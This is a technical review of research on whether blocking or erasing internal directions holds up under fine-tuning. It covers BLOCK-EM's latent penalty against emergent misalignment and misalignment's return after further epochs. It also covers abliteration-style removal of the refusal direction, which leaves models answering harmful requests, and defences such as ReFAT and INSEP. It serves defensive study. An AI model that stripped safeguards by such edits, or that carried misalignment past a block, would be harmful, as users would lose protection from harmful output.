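The loss in profession accuracy from erasing gender has shrunk quickly, so much of the earlier loss came from the methods and not from any unavoidable overlap between gender and profession. The loss also depends on the model. Akbari and colleagues lost little profession accuracy when they erased gender from the representations of a more capable model, DeepSeek-LLM-7B, with profession labels available.

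None of these results proves that the information is gone. When a probe performs at chance, that rules out only the kinds of predictor that the experimenters trained. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that general nonlinear erasure is intractable without detailed knowledge of how the data were generated, since in the worst case a representation could hold a concept in encrypted form. Fine-tuning is unlikely to produce anything that extreme, but it adjusts the layers that write a signal together with the layers that read it, so they could develop a code that is hard to learn with a separately trained probe.

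### From recoverable to used

The information a probe can recover from a model can differ from the information the model uses. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one BERT layer at a time and measured how much worse the model became at filling in missing words. The damage was mild up to layer 8 and greatest at layer 11, although previous research had found that probes recover part of speech best from earlier layers. Erasure with iterative nullspace projection did the most damage at layer 6, but that method removed hundreds of dimensions, so the damage could have come from the loss of other information.

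Scrubbing linear part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA-7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing a random subspace of the same size left the loss at 0.69. The model clearly relied on this information, and any nonlinear traces that remained did not make up for its removal. But the model's weights were frozen, so its layers could not adapt to the changed representations. Fine-tuning with a direction blocked lets them adapt, so the increase in loss is weak evidence that blocking would remain effective during training.

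Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's embeddings of biographies and measured a profession classifier's gender gap, the difference between how often it correctly identifies men's and women's professions. Erasure reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier on the erased embeddings, its accuracy rose from 77.3% to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. Refitting undid about two thirds of the reduction, even though nothing in it rewarded a gender gap.

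A result from He and colleagues suggests how this can happen without any nonlinearity in the embeddings. Suppose that 80% of the women and 20% of the men in a dataset are nurses, and that a linear score for "nurse" is 1 point higher on average for nurses than for other people. Women's average score would then be 0.6 above men's only because more of them are nurses. Linear guardedness requires the two averages to be equal. If the score separates nurses from others equally well among women and men, women must score 0.6 lower than men in the same job. He and colleagues prove more generally that when the task and the concept are associated, a representation cannot guard the concept both overall and within each task category unless it loses its linear information about the task.

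Their second experiment used chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the erased concept was the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for it. LEACE reduced the task AUROC of retrained linear classifiers by 0.176, from 0.907 to 0.731, while small neural networks trained for the same task lost only 0.021. The networks' scores also predicted the presence of a tube with an AUROC of 0.880, compared with 0.569 for the linear classifiers. The true diagnosis alone would predict tubes with an AUROC of 0.886, so this result doesn't prove that the networks detected tubes. The experiment does show that ordinary task training used nonlinear features to recover almost all the useful signal that linear erasure had removed.

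The same conflict can arise when a developer blocks a trait. If the blocked direction carries part of the task, the model can lower its training loss by representing that part elsewhere, and the trait may move with it. Persona vectors reduce this overlap somewhat because the procedure compares answers to the same questions under opposed prompts. He and colleagues tested a comparable precaution, a variant of LEACE that removes only the differences within each diagnosis, and the loss for linear classifiers fell from 0.176 to 0.042.

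But both experiments trained only a small classifier on a fixed representation. The concepts were also facts about the input, which a pretrained model may encode whether or not it uses them, whereas sycophancy is a behavior. To produce it without the usual direction, a model has to infer what the user would like to hear and adjust its answer accordingly. Even perfect erasure of the direction that separates sycophantic from frank answers need not remove information about the user's opinion, so the model may still have the information it needs to be sycophantic. A probe's accuracy does not measure how readily training would turn that information into sycophantic answers, which corresponds to the strength of a route in the toy model.

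A trait can also persist when there is no class difference to erase. If fine-tuning adds the same vector to every activation and makes every answer sycophantic, a probe has no frank answers to compare with the sycophantic ones. An eraser refitted on the model's answers would then remove nothing, and because LEACE preserves the overall mean, the added vector would remain. Comparing the activations with the starting model's on the same text would reveal the vector.

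Belrose and colleagues propose building concept scrubbing into pretraining or fine-tuning, but they leave open whether gradient-based optimisers would "circumvent" it by encoding the concept nonlinearly. To find out, researchers would have to keep the block on while training the language model's own weights, then test the model's behaviour. Erasing the concept from frozen representations cannot answer the question.

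## Blocking misalignment features during fine-tuning: the BLOCK-EM experiments

Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested this kind of blocking with a method called BLOCK-EM. They fine-tuned a language model on bad advice while penalising 20 SAE latents that can control emergent misalignment. After one pass through the data, the model gave bad advice on the subject it was trained on but showed much less misalignment elsewhere. After a second pass, much of the misalignment came back.

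The method builds on evidence that a few features control emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used SAEs to compare models before and after harmful fine-tuning and found several "misaligned persona" features. A toxic persona feature controlled the behaviour most strongly. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, report that a persona direction mediates emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5 models. If a few features control the trait, penalising them might be enough to prevent it.

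### Choosing the latents

The main experiments use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and an SAE with about 131,000 latents, applied to the output of layer 20 of 32. Ustaomeroglu and Qu first fine-tuned a copy of the model, without any block, on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice, which made it broadly misaligned. They then used 44 prompts that test for general misbehaviour, such as deception, to search for latents that could account for the difference between the copy and the original.

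The first stage of the search measures how far each latent moved. If z̄ₖ(x) is the activation of latent k averaged over the tokens of prompt x, its shift is

Δₖ = average over prompts of [ z̄ₖ(x) in the misaligned copy − z̄ₖ(x) in the original ]

Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept the 250 latents with the largest increases and the 250 with the largest decreases.

A latent can shift without affecting behaviour, so the second stage tests each candidate by steering. It adds the latent's direction d, scaled to length 1, to the activation at every token:

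h′ = h + αsd

Here s is the median activation length at layer 20, about 14.9, and α sets the strength and sign of the steering. In the induction test, they steer the original model in the direction the latent moved during fine-tuning and record how much misalignment appears. In the repair test, they steer the misaligned copy in the opposite direction and record how much disappears. The latent's score is the sum of the two changes. For example, a latent that raised misalignment in the original from 0% to 10% and lowered it in the copy from 40% to 26% would score 24 points. The 40 best latents from each group go on to the third stage.

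The second stage uses the same strengths for every latent (0.7 for induction and 0.4 for repair), but some latents make the model's answers incoherent at lower strengths than others do. The third stage therefore tests each latent at strengths from 0 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05 and scores it at the highest strength that leaves no more than 10% of answers incoherent. Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept the 20 highest-scoring latents, whose scores averaged 24 points.

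These interventions are large, since at α = 0.7 the added vector is 70% as long as a typical activation. Steering at that strength shows that a latent can control misalignment, but fine-tuning may have produced the misalignment in some other way. The first stage strengthens the evidence that fine-tuning acted through these latents, because every latent that passed the steering tests had also moved during fine-tuning.

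### The one-sided penalty

Ustaomeroglu and Qu then went back to the original model and fine-tuned it with an extra term in the loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × block loss

The block loss is the one-sided penalty on SAE latents given earlier. For each token, it sums the squared differences between the chosen latents' activations and their activations in a frozen copy of the original model. It counts only changes towards misalignment, which are increases for latents in K⁺ and decreases for latents in K⁻.

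Suppose a latent in K⁺ has an activation of 2.0 on a token in the frozen copy. If its activation in the model being trained is 2.5, it adds 0.25 to the sum for that token. If its activation is 1.5, it adds nothing. The model can therefore keep using these latents as much as the original did.

The block loss averages over only the tokens of the training answers. When the training data are about finance, the penalty constrains the latents only while the model processes bad financial advice. The misalignment tests use other questions, which the model answers in its own words. A latent could stay at its base value on the training text and rise on those answers without increasing the block loss.

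### One epoch of training

Ustaomeroglu and Qu measured misalignment with 29 prompts that they had not used to choose the latents. Two language models graded the severity of misalignment in each answer from 1 to 5, and grades of 4 and 5 counted as misaligned. The original model's misalignment rate was 0%. The rates given earlier come from this test after one epoch: 40% without the penalty, 21% at λ = 10³, and 2.8% at λ = 10⁵, where 12% of answers were incoherent.

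The blocked models still learned the task. On new finance questions, they gave bad advice about as often at λ = 10³ as without a penalty, and their training loss rose only modestly even at higher penalty strengths. A model can therefore fit the data by learning to give bad financial advice without becoming broadly harmful, and the penalty made training more likely to produce this fairly narrow solution.

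Part of the loss of coherence seems to come from the layers above the block, which the penalty's gradient does not reach. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze layers 21 to 32, raising λ reduced misalignment from 38% to 3%, and incoherence stayed near its unblocked level even at λ = 50,000.

The 20 latents from the finance experiment also worked when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained on other datasets, which included bad health, legal and career advice and code with deliberate vulnerabilities. At λ = 13,000, averaged over six domains, the penalty reduced misalignment by 93%. Incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the intended task fell by 4.14% relative to unblocked training. Latents chosen with a model trained on bad health advice also reduced misalignment in the finance runs. Because latents transfer between datasets, a developer would not need to train a misaligned copy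 for each new one. Repeating the whole procedure with new SAEs and new latents also substantially reduced misalignment in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The fall from 40% to 2.8% on the same 29 prompts is too large to put down to the number of prompts or their wording, but the exact rates are less certain. Each prompt accounts for about 3.4 percentage points, and *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that longer test prompts substantially change the measured misalignment of Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Neither rate predicts how often users would see misaligned answers. General prompts can also miss misalignment that depends on context, as in the fishing-trip case described earlier. A model trained on bad financial advice might pass these 29 prompts and still give harmful answers to broader questions in a financial setting.

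The penalty's value predicts behaviour poorly. On the training text, the penalty fell close to zero at every strength Ustaomeroglu and Qu tried, including λ = 10³, where 21% of answers to the test prompts were misaligned.

### Which latents, and how many

Penalising 20 latents chosen at random did not reduce misalignment. This rules out the possibility that penalising any 20 latents would work, but it is a weak control because most SAE latents are inactive on any given text, so 20 picked at random from 131,000 may seldom have triggered the penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also skipped the steering tests and penalised the 20 latents with the largest shifts. These latents do change during fine-tuning, yet penalising them reduced misalignment much less than the full procedure did. The steering tests therefore helped select more effective latents to penalise than shift size alone did.

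The direction of movement also matters. The effect weakened when Ustaomeroglu and Qu shuffled the latents between K⁺ and K⁻, and when they penalised only one of the two groups. Suppression was much weaker when they repeated the procedure at layer 32, the last layer, but that comparison is imperfect because the SAE for layer 32 came from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, not the instruction-tuned version.

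The number of latents had a less regular effect. Misalignment fell as Ustaomeroglu and Qu enlarged the set from 1 latent to 20, with a pronounced drop between 10 and 13. Penalising only the three added latents suppressed misalignment weakly, so the drop depends on penalising enough latents at once.

One explanation is that the latents can substitute for one another. If ten were penalised, training could still raise the others, and blocking would become effective only when few good substitutes were left. In that case, the trait would already be moving between representations during the first epoch. Comparing the unpenalised latents in the blocked and unblocked runs would test this. If they rose further in the blocked runs, they were compensating for the block.

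Ustaomeroglu and Qu also tried sets of up to 100 latents, drawn from several differently trained models. Larger sets generally reduced misalignment further, but the largest also made the model worse at the intended task. At a given size, the source of the latents made little difference. The best of these sets had 42 latents, but its published results are inconsistent. The reduction in misalignment is 97.7% in the main text and 95.1% in an appendix figure caption, and the two also differ on whether incoherence rose or fell.

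### Other defences during training

Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared BLOCK-EM with four alternatives. Inoculation prompting adds a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts, so that the model has less reason to adopt it as a default. Preventative steering adds an unwanted trait direction during training. Test-time steering leaves training alone and pushes the finished model away from the trait. The fourth alternative penalises any change in the model's output probabilities:

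total loss = task loss + λ × D(trained model, original model)

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, computed on the training data, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Averaged over six domains, BLOCK-EM prevented more misalignment than any of the four, with a similar loss of task performance.

BLOCK-EM's results differ from the KL penalty's because the KL penalty opposes all changes to the model's outputs, including those needed to learn to give bad financial advice. BLOCK-EM restricts 20 latents, each in one direction, and leaves the model free to change in other ways.

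Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, separately compared defences other than BLOCK-EM. They trained models on four harmful datasets, covering code, law, medicine and security. They wanted a defence that prevents broad misalignment but lets the model learn harmless tasks and even the narrow bad behaviour in the data, because they think a company offering fine-tuning to customers should interfere as little as possible. Their overall ratings were as follows.

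| Defence | Prevents broad misalignment | Learns harmless tasks | Learns the narrow bad behaviour | Stays coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Preventative steering | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Inoculation prompting | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Adding random safe examples | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adding selected safe examples | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

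The ratings leave out some variation. Inoculation prompting worked well in a 32-billion-parameter model but less well in a 7-billion-parameter one. The KL penalty did badly on an artificial arithmetic task that required the model to depart from its usual behaviour.

The best method in this comparison changes the data instead of restricting the model. Kaczér and colleagues take question–answer pairs from a general dataset and give each pair the score

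(average loss under misaligned models − loss under the aligned model) / (loss under the aligned model + ε)

where ε is a small constant that stops pairs with an unusually low loss from dominating. A high score means that the aligned model finds the answer likely and the misaligned models find it unlikely. Mixing the highest-scoring pairs into the training data makes misalignment costly, because a misaligned model would predict those answers badly. Many of the top pairs turned out to be refusals, which made the model's answers to general questions less coherent, so Kaczér and colleagues filtered them out. Like BLOCK-EM, the method requires a developer to train some misaligned models first, though not on the dataset in question.

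Unlike a penalty on a fixed set of latents, added examples still penalise misalignment if it moves to other representations, because misalignment raises the loss on those examples whichever representation carries it.

These two comparisons cannot be combined into a ranking, because Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not test added examples and the two groups used different models and data. The BLOCK-EM comparison also covers only one epoch of training, so it does not show which defence would last longest. Some of the alternatives also fail later. Kaczér and colleagues cite earlier evidence that misalignment spreads after a KL-regularised model receives only a little further training without the penalty. Dubiński and colleagues describe an experiment by Bejjani in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was trained on risky financial advice under various inoculation prompts. The prompts that best prevented misalignment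 in ordinary use also brought it out most strongly when they appeared again after training.

### Misalignment returns with more training

Ustaomeroglu and Qu next trained for more epochs with the penalty still in place. Their one-epoch runs had lowered the learning rate steadily from 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ to zero. For the longer runs they held it at 3.75 × 10⁻⁵, the average rate over that decline, so that the first epoch would change the model roughly as much as a one-epoch run had.

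Misalignment rose gradually as training continued, even with strong penalties, much as the trait does in the toy model when only a slow route remains. The most closely examined model had trained for two epochs at λ = 3,000 and gave misaligned answers about 32% of the time. In the one-epoch runs, a penalty a third as strong held the rate to 21%.

The misalignment returned within two epochs, which is fewer than 200 updates. Each epoch takes about 92 updates, with 5,900 examples in batches of 64. Many practical fine-tuning runs are longer.

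The block loss stayed near zero throughout the longer runs, which Ustaomeroglu and Qu take as evidence that the penalised latents had not become active again. This inference is sound for the training text because, with λ = 3,000, a block loss of 0.001 would add 3 to the total loss, so the latents can hardly have moved past their base values there. But the block loss was also near zero in the one-epoch runs that left 21% of answers misaligned. To show that the penalised latents do not carry the trait that returned, researchers would have to measure their activity while the model writes misaligned answers to the test prompts.

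Ustaomeroglu and Qu consider three explanations for the return of misalignment. The penalised latents may have changed meaning, the layers after layer 20 may have learned to produce misalignment by themselves, or other directions at layer 20 may have replaced the penalised latents in producing it.

### Drift in the meaning of the latents

The SAE stays fixed while the model changes during fine-tuning. To check for drift, Ustaomeroglu and Qu rely mainly on the light check described earlier, which tests whether the SAE still reconstructs layer-20 activations well. This check could miss two latents exchanging roles, because the reconstruction error could stay the same. They also cite earlier findings that SAE latents usually keep their function when a base model becomes a chat model.

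A better check would repeat the steering tests on the model in which misalignment had returned. If the original 20 latents could still induce misalignment there, they would have kept at least that part of their function. Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not rerun these tests for the original latents and instead used their scores from the first search for comparisons.

BLOCK-EM also repeated the extended training with layers 21 to 32 frozen, and misalignment still returned. Frozen layers produce the same output from any given layer-20 activation as they did in the original model, so the later layers cannot have changed how they use the penalised latents. This is indirect evidence that drift is a less likely explanation, and it is stronger evidence than the reconstruction check. However, the earlier layers could still have changed when those latents become active.

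### Bypass through later layers

The frozen-layer run tested the second explanation. Misalignment returned even with layers 21 to 32 frozen, so training those layers is not necessary for its return. They might still contribute when they are trained, as in the main runs.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu used activation patching to look for such a contribution. They replaced some of the two-epoch model's activations with those of the original model on the same text. In the first experiment, they patched the prompt tokens' activations at one layer and then let the model write its answer normally. Patching a layer before layer 20 reduced misalignment more than patching layer 20 or a later one.

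They call this weak evidence that the earlier layers matter. Another reason for caution is that early patches would tend to have larger effects regardless of where the misalignment arose. A patch at layer 5 can affect everything that layers 6 to 32 compute from the prompt, while a patch at layer 30 can affect only the last two layers.

The second experiment is more informative. For each token of the answer, Ustaomeroglu and Qu ran the original model on the text so far and inserted its layer-20 activation at the newest token into the two-epoch model. They did not change the later layers, which had undergone extended training. Misalignment fell from about 32% to 0%, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals. The trained later layers therefore do not produce misalignment from the original model's layer-20 activations for the answer, but depend on a signal already present at layer 20 of the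 two-epoch model.

This patch identifies the layer that carries the signal but not the direction. It replaces the whole activation at layer 20, including any part along the penalised latents and everything else that fine-tuning had changed there, so it may have restored the original model's behaviour in general. The experimenters could check this by asking the patched model for financial advice. Resetting only the 20 penalised latents to their original values would test relocation more directly. If the misalignment survived, that would show that those latents no longer carry it.

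### Other directions at layer 20

To look for substitutes, Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their three-stage search, comparing the two-epoch model with the original. They found 20 latents at layer 20 that could still steer misalignment. The latents' average score was 14 points, compared with 24 for the first set. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the repair half of the score depends on how much misalignment there is to remove, and the two-epoch model was less misaligned than the unblocked copy used in the first search.

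These new latents moved during blocked training and can influence the behaviour, so they are plausible substitutes for the blocked ones. But steering can suppress misalignment without acting on its cause. A vector that pushes the model towards ordinary helpful answers would lower the misalignment score regardless of what had raised it. A more specific test would return all the new latents to their original values together, without pushing any of them further. If the misalignment disappeared, that would show it had depended on them.

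Ustaomeroglu and Qu also tested the new latents by repeating the extended training while penalising a combined set drawn from both searches. Misalignment was lower than when they penalised only the original 20 latents, at every stage of training and for every penalty strength they tried.

The combined set contained 100 latents, five times as many as the original. The one-epoch experiments had already shown that larger sets suppress misalignment more and that the source of the latents matters little. The improvement could therefore come from the size of the set rather than from the new latents. Comparing it with 100 latents from the first search alone would test this. Even without that comparison, the result supports the general form of the third explanation. Blocking more of layer 20 suppresses misalignment more, so the original 20 latents did not cover every direction that could support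 misalignment.

Finding these other directions does not show that training created them. Half of a latent's score depends on how well it induces misalignment in the original model. A latent that does well on that half could produce the behaviour before blocked training, so training only had to make the model use it more. The search also favours old directions, because it covers only the latents of an SAE built before fine-tuning. If blocked training had produced a new representation that none of these latents matched well, the search would probably have missed it.

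Ustaomeroglu and Qu conclude that a substitute at or before layer 20 is the most likely explanation. The evidence supports this, but it does not meet all three conditions for relocation. The behaviour is present after training, which meets the first. The blocked latents show little activity on the training text, but nobody has measured them on the misaligned answers. Steering with the new latents can change the behaviour, but nobody has shown that these latents produce it in the trained model.

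### What the training data reward

Ustaomeroglu and Qu deliberately chose training data that makes BLOCK-EM's task unusually hard. Every example in the finance dataset is bad advice, so every update trains the model to give bad advice. The penalty must keep this behaviour from spreading while still letting the model learn it.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) helps explain why training keeps pushing a blocked model toward general misalignment. Soligo et al. found that a model can represent the narrow behaviour alone, but that it learned to do so only when a KL penalty was added to training. General misalignment achieves a lower loss on the harmful data and is more robust to perturbations. Training can therefore still reduce the loss of a blocked model that has learned the narrow behaviour by making it more generally misaligned, and further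 epochs allow more time for this to happen.

*Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (2026) offers a different explanation. Models represent more features than they have dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap, and strengthening one feature also strengthens those with nearby directions. Using SAEs on several models, including Llama-3.1-8B, the study finds that features of misalignment-inducing data lie closer to features of harmful behaviour than features of other data do. Removing the training examples nearest to toxic features reduced misalignment by 34.5%. On this account, learning to give bad advice would strengthen many harmful features as a side effect, even if general misalignment did not improve the fit to the data, and a penalty on 20 of them would not stop the others from strengthening.

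The two explanations have different implications for fine-tuning on better data. If misalignment returns because it lowers the loss, it should return more slowly when only a few examples are bad, because it could then reduce the loss only slightly. If it returns through overlap between features, the effect should depend on how close the task's features are to harmful ones, and a mostly sound dataset on an unrelated subject might hardly bring it back at all. Under either explanation, misalignment probably returned faster in these experiments than it would if a developer fine-tuned on ordinary data with a few bad examples.

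## Behaviours that return after their direction is removed from the weights

BLOCK-EM applied its penalty throughout training, and misalignment still came back. Glass and colleagues studied a weaker block, in which they edited a direction in the weights once and then fine-tuned the models without preventing training from undoing the edit. In one experiment, they removed the direction for refusing harmful requests. Supervised fine-tuning brought refusal back in all five models, but it restored less than 2% of what the edit had removed from the weights.

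Developers usually want a model to refuse such requests, so this experiment removes the direction for a good behaviour rather than a bad trait. It raises the same question of whether gradient descent repairs the missing direction or uses something else when the data reward the behaviour.

### Two edits and two kinds of training

The five models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters. In the three Llama models, the edit removed the whole component along the refusal direction from every matrix that writes to the residual stream. In Qwen3-14B and SOLAR-10.7B, it removed only part of that component, in an amount that varied by layer. A separate edit made answers shorter by amplifying a direction for brevity.

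Glass and colleagues then trained each edited model in two ways, starting from the same edited weights each time. The first was supervised fine-tuning, with one pass through about 262,000 examples from OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset. They estimate that 0.1% of OpenOrca's answers are refusals, so each model trained on roughly 260 refusals. The second was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model writes its own answers and a second model scores them. A similar share of the RLHF prompts was harmful, and complying with them earned a low score.

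Glass and colleagues used full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, instead of LoRA because they wanted to test the worst case for an edit. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) supports this choice with evidence on a different kind of edit, changes to a model's factual knowledge. It reports that later fine-tuning also destroys these edits, and that full fine-tuning destroys many more of them than LoRA does.

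### How much of the behaviour returned

The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused, as judged by a language model. The last column is a control in which the same supervised fine-tuning started from the unedited model.

| Model | Edit | Before edit | After edit | Edit, then supervised fine-tuning | Edit, then RLHF | No edit, supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
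| Llama-3.2-3B | Full | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Full | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% | 99% |
| Llama-3-8B | Full | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% | 96% |
| Qwen3-14B | Partial | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% | 98% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | Partial | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% | 79% |
| Mean | | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% | 94% |

The control matters most for SOLAR. After the same fine-tuning, the unedited model had a refusal rate of 79%, and the edited model's rate was 17 percentage points lower. Without that comparison, refusal would appear to have recovered completely, because the edited model's rate was slightly higher than before the edit. Across the five models, the edit's remaining effect averaged 33 points.

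Relative to the original refusal rates, supervised fine-tuning undid about 95% of the edit's effect in the two partially edited models and about half in the Llama models. The type of edit or the model family could explain this difference, because no model received both types of edit.

RLHF barely changed the refusal rate left by the edit. This doesn't show that RLHF preserves edits better than supervised fine-tuning in general, and Glass and colleagues warn against comparing the two methods because the datasets and settings differed. The learning rate for RLHF was a tenth of the one for supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning can also reward only the answers a model writes, so there are few refusals to reward when the model refuses 1% of harmful requests, whereas supervised fine-tuning includes refusals in its training data.

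Brevity persisted better on average. When asked for a brief answer, the original models wrote an average of 107.8 tokens, and the edit cut this to 60.7. The edited models averaged 68.6 tokens after supervised fine-tuning and 59.4 after RLHF. RLHF without the edit gave 95.9 tokens, so the edit accounted for most of the reduction. The models differed after supervised fine-tuning. The Llama models' answers stayed as short as before or became shorter, while SOLAR's went from 72 tokens back to 128. Glass and colleagues do not report how supervised fine-tuning changed the length of unedited models' answers, so SOLAR may have lost the edit's effect, or the training may have lengthened its answers.

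They attribute the difference between refusal and brevity to the data, which contained refusals but little that explicitly favoured long answers. This is plausible, but they did not vary the number of refusals. Training on OpenOrca with the refusals filtered out would show whether the 260 or so refusals caused the recovery, or whether general instruction training was enough.

### Measuring whether training undid the edit

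To see whether fine-tuning had reversed the edit, Glass and colleagues examined the attention and MLP output matrices. For a matrix W and a trait direction v, the row of numbers vᵀW gives how strongly each input to W makes it write along v. Their recovery ratio compares the length of this row at different stages:

ρ = (‖vᵀW(tuned)‖ − ‖vᵀW(edited)‖) / (‖vᵀW(original)‖ − ‖vᵀW(edited)‖)

A value of 0 means that the matrix writes along v as weakly as it did just after the edit, and 1 means that it has regained its original strength. The reversal fraction asks instead how far training moved the weights back towards their original values. If E is the change made by the edit and U is the change made by fine-tuning, then

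reversal fraction = −⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²

where ⟨U, E⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries.

The recovery ratio and the reversal fraction can differ. Suppose W has two inputs, and vᵀW was (3, 4) originally and (0, 0) after a full edit. If training brings it to (0.3, 0.4), both measures equal 10%. If training brings it to (4, −3), its length is 5 again, so the recovery ratio is 100%, but the reversal fraction is zero because 4 × 3 − 3 × 4 = 0. The matrix then writes along v as strongly as it did before the edit, but in response to a different pattern of inputs.

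In the supervised refusal runs, the recovery ratio averaged 1.0% and never exceeded 1.9%. The reversal fraction was at most 0.79% in any of the 20 runs, which covered five models, two edits and two kinds of training. Fine-tuning therefore did not restore the weights that the edit had removed.

The runs with more behavioural recovery did not have clearly higher recovery ratios either (r = 0.23, p = 0.32). This is weaker evidence than the low ratios themselves, because even if the 20 runs were independent, the data would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.61.

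### Whether the old direction could carry refusal again

Glass and colleagues conclude that behaviour recovers through other pathways. They suspect that the old direction no longer controls refusal, but they neither tested this nor identified another pathway. They measured weights, but whether the trait moved to other representations depends on activations, and small changes in weights could have restored a large activation along v.

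If a partial edit leaves 40% of the original component in a matrix, inputs 2.5 times as large restore the full reading along v. Training can enlarge those inputs by changing earlier weights. Both measures would stay at zero because the edited matrix would not have changed. In Qwen and SOLAR, where refusal returned most fully, the old direction may be active again.

This explanation fails for the Llama models, because a matrix with no component along v writes nothing along v, however large its inputs are. Training would have to restore some of that component. But the recovery ratio and the reversal fraction both weight every input equally, while refusal may depend on only a few. Suppose the edit removed 10,000 weights of equal size, and only one of their inputs is active on harmful requests. Restoring that weight would bring back the whole reading on those requests, yet the recovery ratio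 would be only 1% and the reversal fraction 0.01%. Refusal is unlikely to depend on a single input, but gradient descent concentrates its changes on inputs that are active in the training examples.

The toy model gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. The edit resets the weight on the main route to zero but leaves the route open, so gradient flow would relearn the behaviour mostly through that route, which is still the strongest. One measurement fits this account. In the supervised refusal runs, fine-tuning changed the weights along v about 2.5 times as much as along a random direction, relative to the original weights. Glass and colleagues stress that these changes were nearly at right angles to the pattern the edit had removed, but the angle describes which inputs write along v, and later layers receive the same signal whichever inputs produced it.

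The Llama results suggest relocation but don't establish it. The refusal rate returned to between 45% and 63% with very little of v restored in the weights, which meets the first condition for relocation and makes the second plausible. To establish the second, researchers would have to measure the reading along v on the requests that the tuned models refuse, then project v out again and count the refusals.

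### Training a model to refuse without its direction

*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* introduces ReFAT, which trains a model to refuse harmful requests while removing the refusal direction from its activations in some of the forward passes. Refusal is the training target even in those passes, so the model has to learn to refuse without the direction. ReFAT recomputes the direction every four training steps because it can move as the weights change.

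The comparison run used the same data with the direction left in place. The experimenters then removed the refusal direction from each model and measured how often it gave harmful answers.

| Model | No extra training | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

With the direction intact, the ReFAT models gave harmful answers 5% to 8% of the time. Removing the direction raised the Llama model's rate by less than three percentage points, compared with 46 after ordinary refusal training. The two training runs differed only in whether the direction was blocked, so this is good evidence that blocking a direction while rewarding the associated behaviour makes that behaviour less dependent on the direction. General knowledge scores barely changed.

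*INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) later reported much less favourable results. It retrained several defences on eight models and estimated the refusal direction again in each trained model. On Qwen2.5-7B, removing the new estimate gave the ReFAT model a harm score of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.80 for the model without any defence. Refusal still depended on a single direction that the experimenters could find.

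One possible reason is that ReFAT blocks only the current direction and stops blocking the earlier ones. Coalson and Hong's comparison run did the same, and its refusal did not survive the removal of all the directions together. But the retrained ReFAT model may also have been poor at refusing in general. Under an attack that does not change weights or activations, its harm score was 0.53, compared with 0.10 for the undefended model. Brugere and colleagues used the published settings on models that the original experiments had not covered, so their result may reflect how well ReFAT transfers more than where it causes models to represent refusal.

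Their own method, INSEP, penalises the difference between the model's activations for harmful and harmless prompts. At each step it estimates the direction between the two groups' means and trains the model to make the groups overlap along it. It also trains the model to keep giving the answers and refusals it gave before. On Qwen2.5-7B, the harm score after removing a newly estimated direction was 0.05, and the model wrongly refused only about 6% of harmless test prompts.

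This comes close to showing that a model can keep a behaviour while training suppresses the linear signal for it. The model must still distinguish harmful prompts somehow to refuse them selectively, but Brugere and colleagues did not investigate how. They also did not test directions found by optimising against the trained model, so the signal may be nonlinear or may lie along a direction that a difference of means misses.

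### Spreading refusal by changing the answers

The way training answers are written can have a similar effect, even when no direction is blocked during training. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that refusal is easy to remove because most refusals are short and alike. They fine-tuned three models on longer refusals that describe the topic neutrally, decline the request and explain why. They computed refusal directions from each trained model and removed the most damaging one that left most answers coherent.

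| Model | Ordinary version, before and after removal | Long-refusal version, before and after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100% → 20.7% | 100% → 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100% → 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100% → 96.7% |

Removing the refusal direction also did more general damage to the retrained models than to the ordinary ones. The retrained Llama model lost 4.6 points on a test of general knowledge, compared with 0.7 for the ordinary version, and 11% of its answers became incoherent. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal had become more entangled with the rest of the model.

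The comparison does not isolate the effect of refusal length, because the retrained models had also seen 4,289 additional examples of refusing and there was no control with short refusals to the same requests. Timing is another possible explanation. A conventional refusal begins with the first words of the answer, whereas these models describe the topic first and decline later. A direction estimated from the prompt may therefore miss signals that arise while the model is writing. In that case, refusal would have moved to later tokens, either as well as or instead of moving to other directions.

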